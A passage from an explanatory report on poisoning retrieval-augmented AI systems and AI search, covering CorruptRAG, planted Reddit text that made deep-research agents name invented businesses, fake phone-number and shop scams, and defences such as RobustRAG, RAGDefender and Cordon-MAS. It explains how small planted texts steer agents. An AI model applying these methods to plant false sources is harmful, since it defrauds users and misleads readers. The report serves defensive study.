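| Presents the correct answer as out of date (CorruptRAG) | 46% | 84% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all three attacks. GPT-5.5 recovered against the first two but remained highly vulnerable to CorruptRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues think that a stronger model can check a disputed fact against what it knows, but can't use that knowledge to tell whether something has changed since its training. The forecasting results fit this explanation, because those models had no knowledge of the period they were asked about. But the results on general health questions show that having relevant knowledge isn't always enough.

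Greater capability therefore seems to help only when a model has relevant knowledge and uses it. An operator can influence whether the model uses what it knows. With AstuteRAG, CorruptRAG's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 84% to 6%, even though the planted text claimed to be an update. However, these questions had settled answers, and the researchers did not test whether GPT-5.2 would still accept a true update.

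## Edited forum pages, false web pages and live AI search

In the previous section's tests, researchers gave the model the false document directly. An attacker on the open web first has to get text into the search results, without knowing exactly what users will ask. One way is to add a sentence to a page that search engines already return, such as a Reddit thread. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), using agents that run many web searches for one question and then write a report with citations. Adding about 13 words to one page put an invented product or business into 22–37% of the reports. The test was simulated and assumed that the search engine would show those words to the agent.

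### Many searches, the same few pages

An agent runs many searches and writes its own queries, which change from run to run. STORM, one of the three open-source agents in the study, collected an average of 28 pages per question. An attacker can still target an agent because the queries for a question all concern the same subject and go to the same search engine. A popular thread about cancelling an internet contract, for example, can rank well for most of the queries on that subject.

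Zhang and colleagues measured this with 176 questions in 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrencies and Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Eight platforms that publish users' own posts, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of those came from Reddit. For each agent, at least one user-written page came up for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 topics. STORM retrieved 48 such pages for questions about Comcast's Xfinity service but only one for weight-loss supplements, where the researchers think health authorities' sites dominate the results. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, so these shares are probably higher than for web searches in general.

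The questions also make repeated retrieval of the same page more likely. GPT-5.1 produced most of them by rewording each of 16 original questions ten times. The agent OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing products, but these were all versions of one question, whether the Roomba i3 or the Dyson V15 is the better vacuum cleaner. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess a question's exact wording, but there is weaker evidence that one page can reach people who ask different things about a subject.

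The agents also differed in which pages they kept finding. Of the 181 user-written pages that recurred for STORM or for the third agent, Co-STORM, only 37 recurred for both. An attacker who studied one agent might choose a page that the other does not find repeatedly.

### Edits that never touched the web

The researchers simulated the attack with a program that sat between the agent and the search engine:

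1. They ran the questions normally and, for each agent and topic, picked the user-written page that the search returned most often.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage promoting an invented product or business and shortened it to about 13 words.
3. They ran the questions again. Whenever the search returned the chosen page, the program added the planted words before passing the result to the agent. If the search didn't return the page, the program changed nothing.

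In one example, the planted sentence praised an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, in a thread from a Reddit forum about food in Austin. Without that sentence, Co-STORM's report recommended real restaurants such as Matt's El Rancho and Suerte. When the sentence was added, the report also described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

The agents usually read only a search engine's extract of about 25 words from each Reddit page, because Reddit blocks them from downloading the rest. The program added the planted sentence to that extract. A real search engine may leave a new comment far down a long thread out of its extract, so the simulation skips a step at which a real attack could fail. In a second test, the researchers fetched whole threads from an archive and added about 130 words at the end of each. This test doesn't depend on the extract, and the planted text made up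 at most 4% of what the agent retrieved.

The attacker had other advantages. The researchers picked each page from the same agent's earlier runs on the same questions, while an outsider would have to infer which page to use from ordinary searches or the citations in the agent's reports. The model that wrote the planted text had also seen four-fifths of the questions.

### Exposure, citation and mention

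For each run, the researchers recorded three events:

- **Exposure:** the search returned the altered page, so the agent received the planted text.
- **Citation:** the report cited that page.
- **Mention:** the report named the invented product or business, which was the attacker's main aim.

A report may cite a Reddit thread for one of its genuine comments, so a citation doesn't mean that the planted text had any effect. The chance of a mention is

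Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention | no exposure)

where the vertical bar means "given". Because the names were invented, no report contained one without exposure. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

With one altered page, Co-STORM would receive the planted text for 606 of 1,000 questions and name the invented business in about 307 reports (0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307).

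| Test | Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words, one page's extract | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| 130 words, three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

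The abstract presents two of these mention rates as citation rates. The 38–51% range is the mention rate among exposed runs with one altered page, but the abstract gives it as the share of reports that cite the planted text. The 30–53% range is the mention rate among exposed runs in the test with three full threads, but the abstract gives it as the citation rate for an attack on a whole Reddit forum. Over all runs, the mention rate was 22–37% with one altered page and 18–31% with three full threads.

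When the researchers altered the extracts of all pages from one forum, 51% of STORM's reports and 41% of Co-STORM's named the invented business. OmniThink's rate was 20%, slightly lower than with a single altered page, although its exposure rose from 57% to 86%. OmniThink splits pages into pieces and uses the three closest in meaning to each part of its report, and these often didn't include the planted piece.

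Results also varied by subject. After exposure, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency than an unknown roadside-assistance company. These figures are rough because each topic had only 11 or 22 questions.

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already posting there to influence AI answers. The researchers responded with a test of 460 questions adapted from such forums, mostly about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received it for 99 questions, cited the page for 97 and named the compound for 46:

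99/460 × 46/99 ≈ 0.215 × 0.465 ≈ 0.10

The researchers say the reports recommended a fake compound 10% of the time, but they counted every report that contained its name. In their published example, the report said some users had switched to the compound for better energy and recovery. That is milder than a direct recommendation, though it could still mislead someone deciding what to take.

### Three defences

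The simplest defence is to discard every page from the eight platforms. This prevents exposure to anything planted there, and its measured drawbacks were small. Co-STORM's sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2 per question and its citations from 14.9 to 12.9, because it ran no extra searches to replace the discarded pages. A language model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The diversity of the sources fell from 0.604 to 0.585, on a scale where 0 means they all have the same meaning.

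Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocking makes reports worse. They argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about where to have brunch in Detroit, but their figures don't show it. They tested blocking only on Co-STORM. OmniThink might lose more, because nearly a quarter of the roughly six pages it retrieves per question come from these platforms. A list of eight platforms also leaves out smaller forums and personal websites.

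Filtering the retrieved text was less promising. The researchers used perplexity and two related measures to compare 300 planted extracts with 300 genuine ones. The measures had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.68, but only because the planted text was *smoother* than the genuine posts, as in some of the attacks described earlier.

A language model could instead judge each extract. Checking only user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33–61%. The researchers don't report how many planted texts this check would catch, so their evidence against input filters covers only the three fluency measures.

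The last defence is to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. For each successful attack, the researchers compared the report with one written for the same question without planted text. The average similarity was 0.86–0.89, compared with 0.72–0.80 between clean reports on different questions within the same topic. They conclude that output filters can't spot an attacked report. But answering different questions makes reports less similar, so two clean reports on the same question would make a better baseline. An operator also wouldn't normally have a clean report for comparison, and one added sentence barely changes the overall meaning of a report of about 550 words.

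The researchers did not test looking for Sol Azteca elsewhere before recommending it, a check that a careful reader might make. Some newer models may already do something like this. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports a test of nine models on simulated search results that included one invented company. Six models recommended the company in at least 94% of runs, but Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out because it couldn't verify the company.

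### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers did not attack any commercial system end to end, because that would have meant posting false text where real people could read it. Instead, they counted the sources that two commercial products cited for the same 176 questions. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its 5,157 citations from the user-written platforms and often cited the same pages for several questions. OpenAI's product took only 3 of its 748 citations from them. The same attack might therefore work on Gemini. OpenAI's product looks much harder to attack this way, unless it also reads forum pages that it doesn't cite.

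The agents that the researchers attacked ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might reject more of the planted text. Moderators might also delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it, but they don't always catch false text. One editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of false articles on Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade.

### A false article about hot dogs

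In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

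The conditions strongly favored an attacker. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed essentially no public interest in the subject, so one page could easily dominate it. There was probably no genuine ranking for the chatbots to compare with Germain's. A filter against Reddit and Wikipedia wouldn't have blocked the page, because he published it on his own site.

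Claude may have done better because its search didn't return the page, or because the model read the page but didn't accept it as true. Only the second would be evidence that the model resists false sources, and the published result doesn't show which happened.

### Google's spam policy

Google changed the opening of its spam policy on 15 May 2026. The old wording, quoted by Search Engine Land, defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's search systems "into ranking content highly". The new wording also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

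The new wording added no rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) also reports Google's position that it had already enforced these rules. The change is therefore not evidence that AI Overviews became harder to manipulate in May. It also does not give Google control over what ChatGPT or Perplexity retrieves. Demoting a whole site would be a poor remedy for one false comment on Reddit, because it would also hide the genuine comments.

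### Planted support numbers

Fraudsters use planted text more directly. In September 2026, the company Vigilance Security described a campaign known as Dark Sourcery, in which fraudsters publish posts, PDFs, reviews and fake help pages containing contact details that they control. Someone who asks a chatbot for an airline's phone number may then be given the fraudsters' number and call it without seeing any of these pages. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* describes call centres that offer ordinary help but charge far more than the official fees. The researchers called some of the numbers, and Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the people who answered might ask for card details.

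Vigilance Security says it found tens of thousands of planted pages in a campaign that targets at least 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and several large banks. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that the brand count is the company's own figure, not the result of an independent survey. The count also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT or Gemini repeats a false phone number, and nobody knows how many people have fallen for one. The method was already known before September. Toyo Keizai's *ネットに大量にばらまかれた｢嘘の電話番号｣* reports that another security company, Aurascape, described it in detail in December 2025.

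The researchers say they reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, and that neither accepted them as a security flaw. They say Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside its reward programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Google's spam policy forbids attempts to manipulate its AI answers, so this reply needn't mean that Google tolerates the planted pages.

OpenAI reportedly closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This is a weak reason to dismiss an attack that works only some of the time. If a chatbot gave a false number in 10% of its answers, a tester who asked five times would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it.

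### Risky shopping sites

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested the shopping advice given by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and The Verge published the results in November 2026. Podqi asked the chatbots five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand online and whether it had regional websites. Of 6,795 answers, 9% included a site that Podqi considered risky. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Podqi sells protection against this problem, and Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that one of the brands, Madhappy, is a client.

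Of the 718 domains classed as risky, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Podqi counted dead domains as risky because a fraudster could register them later, but these domains, just over half of the total, were not selling anything during the test.

When a risky site appeared, 57% of the answers presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all answers, so about one answer in 20 recommended one (0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05). ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its affected answers and Perplexity in 2%, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*.

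Podqi wrote the questions itself and included brands that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates may not apply to ordinary shopping. Clubic adds that different AI models classified the sites in the two rounds of testing. The test also can't show whether anyone aimed these pages at chatbots, since a fake shop may be meant only for people who use an ordinary search engine.

An earlier test also found Perplexity the least reliable of the three. In July, the firm Searchable published results from more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers that contained web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or the wrong business. The rate was 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT, Infobae reports.

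### Where good sources are scarce

Many of these errors occurred where a good source was missing or hard to find. Germain chose a subject that nobody else had covered. In Podqi's test, risky sites appeared in 16% of answers about regional websites but only 6% of answers about where to buy a brand. Roughly 40 of the brands in the affected regional answers have no local shop, so there was no correct page to find. Risky sites appeared about half as often for large brands as for small ones.

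A shop that closes can leave a similar gap. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found two copies of the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website among the sources of a ChatGPT answer. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the copied sites belonged to well-known brands whose own websites had closed.

The deep-research study partly supports this explanation. The attacker had almost no user-written pages to exploit on weight-loss supplements, a subject with many authoritative pages. But Austin has plenty of real Mexican restaurants and people who write about them, and the agents still named an invented one, Sol Azteca, in 27–63% of the reports after exposure. Good sources about a real restaurant such as Matt's El Rancho don't contradict a claim about Sol Azteca, so adding more of them wouldn't expose the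 lie. Good sources should be more helpful when a question has a single right answer, such as an airline's phone number. The Dark Sourcery campaign would be a useful test of this because large airlines and banks publish their real numbers, but Vigilance Security's count of brands doesn't measure how often chatbots give the false numbers instead.

OpenAI removed the two copied sites from its search index in June. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* quotes OpenAI as saying that it continues to improve its safeguards against misleading sites in shopping results. Google says it constantly tests and improves its models, and that Gemini shows links so that users can check its answers. A link offers little protection, though, if it leads to the fake shop. Perplexity replied that it is consistently the most accurate AI in research tests and has never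 claimed to be right every time.

None of these statements gives figures from before and after a change, and the July and November tests can't be compared because they used different questions and definitions. Simulated tests suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* reports a test in which nine current models chose Christmas presents from lists that each contained one obviously fake offer. Claude Opus never bought the fake offer in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, bought it 60% of the time.

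## RobustRAG and answering from each passage separately

The success rates in the previous sections come from particular attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often. A certificate is stronger evidence because it is a proof that an answer stays correct if no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages are planted, whatever they contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which it presents as the first defence for RAG systems with such a proof. With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to about 70% of multiple-choice questions, but to only 26–38% of questions that need a short written answer.

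RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage alone and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a vote among several models that all read the same passages lacks this protection, because every model reads the false passage.

### A guarantee from counting votes

The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each passage's answer is a vote for one option. Let *k* be the number of retrieved passages and *k′* the largest number an attacker can replace. Suppose the leading answer has *a* votes before the attack and the runner-up has *b*.

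Replacing k′ passages takes at most k′ votes from the leader and gives the rival at most k′ new ones. The lead after the attack is therefore at least

(a − k′) − (b + k′) = (a − b) − 2k′

This is above zero whenever a − b is greater than 2k′.

Suppose ten passages about OpenAI's CEO produce seven votes for Sam Altman, one for somebody else from an outdated page, and two replies of "I don't know". If an attacker replaces two of the passages that supported Altman, the worst result is 5–3, and Altman still wins. With three replaced, the vote could be tied at 4–4, so the guarantee covers only two planted passages. It holds whatever the planted text says, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

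Xiang and colleagues apply a slightly less strict test when attackers can only add passages. New passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, so the top k − k′ original passages always remain. If the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead among those, it wins. Suppose the bottom three passages in the example were the two that gave no answer and one that supported Altman. The other seven split 6–1, and three planted passages cannot overturn that lead of five. The 2k′ rule is for an attacker who can alter any of the retrieved passages, such as the employee who changes a figure in a genuine document.

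### Combining written answers

Counting votes is harder when the model writes its own answers. "Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" are the same answer, but a program that compares text would count them as different. RobustRAG has two ways around this. The keyword version works as follows:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count.
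3. The program keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(α · n, β), where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, in alphabetical order and without the passages.

For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten passages, if six or more produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two of those answers, so a single planted passage can't get "Tim Cook" accepted by itself. If five or fewer produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so the protection depends on how many passages address the question.

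To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords will always survive, which cannot survive, and which the attacker could keep or remove. They run the model on every combination of the keywords the attacker controls, and certify the question only if all the answers are correct. Fifteen such keywords would give 32,768 combinations. If there are too many to try, they count the question as having no guarantee.

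The decoding version builds one answer token by token. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and a program adds up the probabilities. If the top token leads by more than a margin η, the program uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would choose without any passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. The top token is therefore certain to win if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than η + k′, where k′ is the number of planted passages. With η = 0 and one planted passage, a top token would be safe if the genuine passages gave it 6.2 and the runner-up 0.9, but not if they gave 3.1 and 2.5. This version needs the model's token probabilities, while the keyword version works with any model that returns text.

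### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of several datasets and used Google Search to find ten passages per question. One of the datasets, RealtimeQA, contains questions about recent news. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer stays correct with one planted passage. Ordinary accuracy is measured without an attack.

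| Model and version | RealtimeQA: ordinary | RealtimeQA: certified | Natural Questions: ordinary | Natural Questions: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

The defence reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. With no defence, Mistral answered 69% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and Llama 61%. Without any passages, they answered only 8% and 2% correctly, so both models depended on the passages.

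When the researchers gave Mistral the RealtimeQA questions with answer options, RobustRAG could use the simple vote. Mistral's ordinary accuracy was 81% and its certified accuracy was 71%. The 10-point gap, compared with 33 points for written answers, suggests that combining free-text answers loses much of the guarantee. The options may also help the model get a usable answer from each passage.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and actual attacks did much less damage than it allows. A PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage cut undefended Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA to 16%. With the keyword version of RobustRAG, accuracy under attack was 72%, and the attacker's answer appeared in 15% of responses. An attacker who wrote text specifically for RobustRAG might push accuracy on these questions below 72%, but one planted passage can't push it below the certified 38%.

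The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and it reaches zero when five of the ten retrieved passages are planted. Retrieving more passages strengthens it, but the gains are smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages are less useful.

The researchers also tested short biographies, which GPT-3.5 scored from 0 to 100. Mistral's biographies scored 78 without a defence and 63–71 with one, and the certified scores were 46–51. These guarantees are looser because they cover only another language model's score, and because for some settings the researchers checked a random 100 of the possible biographies instead of all of them.

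### What the proof assumes

RobustRAG cannot check how many passages are planted. If an attacker's texts fill all five places, as PoisonedRAG's usually did, every passage supports the false answer and it wins. The bound is also on the number of planted passages, so one attacker with three websites, or perhaps one long document that the system has cut into pieces, could take up several places.

Certification also needs the original passages and the correct answer, which a live system doesn't have. The 38% applies to a set of test questions, so an operator can't use it to tell a user that a particular answer is safe.

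Enough passages must also contain the answer, and a check in the CorruptRAG paper suggests that often fewer than three out of five do. If the right answer gets two votes and no other answer gets any, the 2k′ rule doesn't allow for even one planted passage, because that would require a lead greater than two.

Each passage also has to answer the question by itself. Suppose a user asks who founded the company that published *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One passage names Ubisoft as the publisher and another names its founders, but neither answers the question alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and using RobustRAG on each, but they didn't test this.

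Questions whose answers have many parts raise a similar problem. If only one passage mentions that exporters were converting foreign earnings, the keyword version may drop that cause of the renminbi's rise. SafeRAG's silver noise, which repeats one true part of the answer in several passages, would probably make this worse because the repeated part would get the most votes.

Having the model read passages in small groups can reduce these losses. With groups of three, the decoding version regained the seven points of accuracy that Mistral had lost on RealtimeQA. But certified accuracy fell, because ten passages make only four groups, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the votes.

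The extra model calls made RobustRAG 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than an ordinary system in the researchers' tests on Mistral. Each call covers a single passage, so ten calls take less than ten times as long as an ordinary system's one call.

### Keeping passages that agree

Three of RobustRAG's researchers later worked on a method that keeps more of the original text. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that voting on keywords or token probabilities throws away too much information. They use the separate answers only to decide which passages the model should read:

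1. The model answers from each passage alone.
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. A program finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads the full passages in that set and writes the final answer.

If passages 1, 3 and 4 name Altman and passages 2 and 5 name Cook, the model reads only 1, 3 and 4. The program checks every possible set, which is practical for up to about 20 passages. For longer lists, the researchers sample smaller groups of passages, giving more weight to reliable ones.

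If the smaller model never made a mistake, this method would keep exactly the genuine passages whenever fewer than half were planted. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows for mistakes, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the smaller model's error rates stay below certain limits. The rate at which it wrongly detects a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below μ/m, where m is the number of genuine passages and μ is less than 1/2. With eight genuine passages and two planted ones, the limit is 1/16, or about 6%. With sixteen and four, it is about 3%.

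As the number of passages grows, the probability of excluding every planted passage approaches 1, but the limit on false contradictions becomes stricter. The chosen contradiction model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure the error rates the theorem requires, and the scores give no assurance that the model meets them. RobustRAG's certificate for short answers doesn't depend on any such error rate.

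The two papers also disagree about search rank. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can choose the planted passage's rank. For a company's own knowledge base, it is safer to assume the attacker controls rank, because rank there usually reflects only relevance and a planted passage may well come first.

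A more basic difficulty is that some planted text contradicts nothing. Shen and colleagues consider an advertiser who wants a product to appear in Google's AI Overview, and they argue that the planted answer would have to differ from the genuine ones. But a recommendation can differ from others without contradicting them. A passage recommending the invented restaurant Sol Azteca doesn't contradict passages recommending other restaurants, so a contradiction model could correctly keep them all.

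PRA-RAG, a method from 2026, also looks for a trustworthy subset, but it compares the passages' vectors instead of the model's answers. It samples several combinations of retrieved texts, uses the geometry of their vectors to pick a subset that planted text has affected little, and merges that subset into one representation. Its developers derived a limit on how much planted text can affect the result. They report attack success as low as 1% with 71% accuracy. A single altered figure might be harder to catch this way, since Patil found that such an edit barely changes a passage's vector.

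### When most passages are planted

RobustRAG treats agreement between passages as evidence for an answer, while RAGDefender treats very close similarity between passages as a sign that they were planted. In Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, the planted passages for MS-MARCO questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for the genuine ones.

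For questions about a single fact, RAGDefender first estimates how many passages are planted. It sorts the passages into two clusters and finds the five most prominent words. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it assumes the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. It then removes the estimated number of passages, starting with those that appear most often in the closest pairs. The filter doesn't use a language model, so it is fast and takes little compute.

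RAGDefender can classify most of the passages as planted, so it can still work when planted passages would win a vote. On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every genuine one, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 3% of questions with RAGDefender and 84% with RobustRAG.

Kim and colleagues then altered the planted text to evade their own filter, RAGDefender, using synonyms, different sentence structures, or both. The attacks succeeded 8–13% of the time against RAGDefender. Against RobustRAG, they succeeded 73% of the time with synonyms, 79% with new sentence structures and 80% with both.

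These figures are consistent with RobustRAG's certificate, because the test used twice as many planted passages as genuine ones. With ten planted and five genuine passages, the attacker wins the vote 10–5 even if every genuine passage gives the right answer. The 2k′ rule would require a lead of more than 20 votes, which is impossible with only 15 passages. Even the lowest ratio in the researchers' main comparison, one planted passage for each genuine one, is outside the bound. The changes in wording also mattered little, since attack success against RobustRAG was already 76% when the attacker had only made the planted passages less alike.

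PoisonedRAG's results are a fair warning to operators that, in some systems, an attacker could realistically plant most of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues say that RobustRAG needs a defence at the retrieval step to keep the number of planted passages low.

RAGDefender has no proof of its own, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that planted passages may not always form tight clusters. On single-fact questions, it always removes at least one passage, because neither cluster can be empty. In their tests, accuracy without an attack fell by at most two percentage points. A single planted passage is harder to defend against, as it was for TrustRAG. In a HotpotQA test with one planted passage, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time on a small open model.

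The benefit also depended on the rest of the system. With six planted passages for each genuine one on MS-MARCO, RAGDefender reduced attack success from 57% to 10% in one RAG design but only from 87% to 78% in another.

Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender takes 0.77 seconds per question and RobustRAG takes 9.55. But RAGDefender's time is almost the same for all six language models, which suggests that this figure excludes the time needed to write the answer.

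### Checked claims instead of raw text

RobustRAG's model still reads every planted passage, though only one at a time. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, keep the retrieved text away from the model that writes the final answer. They divide the work among four agents, each a language model with its own task:

1. An extractor reads the passages and turns each factual statement into a short record. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports) and an object (sleep), along with its source.
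2. An auditor compares the records and rejects risky ones.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining records are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. A writer answers from the approved records alone.

The auditor calculates a risk score for each claim:

R = I · (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims from other sources about the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. A claim with I = 0.9 and S = 0.2 has an R of 0.72, so the auditor rejects it. If half of the other claims agreed with it, R would be 0.45 and the claim would pass.

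Yu and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from each of five datasets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The planted text came from Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write false passages that survive rewording and reranking. A language model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim for 27.5% of questions with no defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS.

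The comparison may be unfair to RobustRAG. In one published example, its output mentions that "both groups" support the false claim, which suggests the researchers split the ten passages into only two groups. One planted passage could then tie the vote, and RobustRAG's guarantee would offer no protection.

When no text was planted, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, and only 40% on HotpotQA, because its extractor handles each document separately and can miss facts that need to be combined. The answers it did give were right more often than the undefended system's. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system, and it mostly declined where the undefended system gave a wrong answer. It took 2.2 times as long as the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much.

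The auditor seems to provide more of the protection than keeping raw text away from the writer, which is the explanation Yu and colleagues give. When they removed the auditor in their tests, attack success rose from 6% to 41% on average, although the writer still saw only short records. Turning text into records removes hidden instructions and persuasive wording, but it doesn't remove false claims such as "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI".

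The auditor relies on agreement between sources, so it fails when planted documents support one another. In a test of this attack, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit. CorruptRAG texts, planted five at a time, succeeded on 26% of SciFact questions even after the researchers had the auditor check whether claims were plausible. They recommend adding evidence from outside the retrieved documents, such as provenance records or a verified database.

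The low attack rate in the main test is also less certain than it looks. Another random sample gave an average of 0.8% across the five datasets, but a larger sample of 100 SciFact questions gave a rate of 26.5%, compared with 2% in the main test.

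## What the cases share, where they differ, and when layers add protection

Developers usually test a defence on attacks they have chosen themselves, which makes the success rates in the earlier sections hard to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, released in May 2025, compares 13 attacks and seven defences on more equal terms. The simplest defences barely reduced false answers, while the best defence, TrustRAG, cut them from 78% to 4%. Later tests show that such rankings depend on how many texts the attacker plants and what the researchers count as a success.

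### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a particular false answer. Three try to make it decline a question, and three more do so only when the question contains a trigger, such as "OpenAI". For each goal, the researchers prepared 100 questions that the system didn't already answer as the attacker wanted. Contriever retrieved five passages per question, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers.

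The table averages the published results on Natural Questions and leaves out the trigger attacks.

| Defence | False-answer attacks: success | False-answer attacks: correct answers | Refusal attacks: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 77% |
| Rewording the question | 79% | 12% | 80% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 14% | 79% |
| Vector-length filter | 78% | 14% | 78% |
| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 3% |
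| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 2% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 25% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 1% |

AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, which prompt the model to assess its passages critically, stopped almost all of the refusals but only about half of the false answers.

The test probably overstates how well TrustRAG works. The published retrieval scores imply that CorruptRAG's texts filled most of the five places, although the attack needs only one text. Extra planted texts make TrustRAG's task easier, and it did much worse against DenialRAG's single text.

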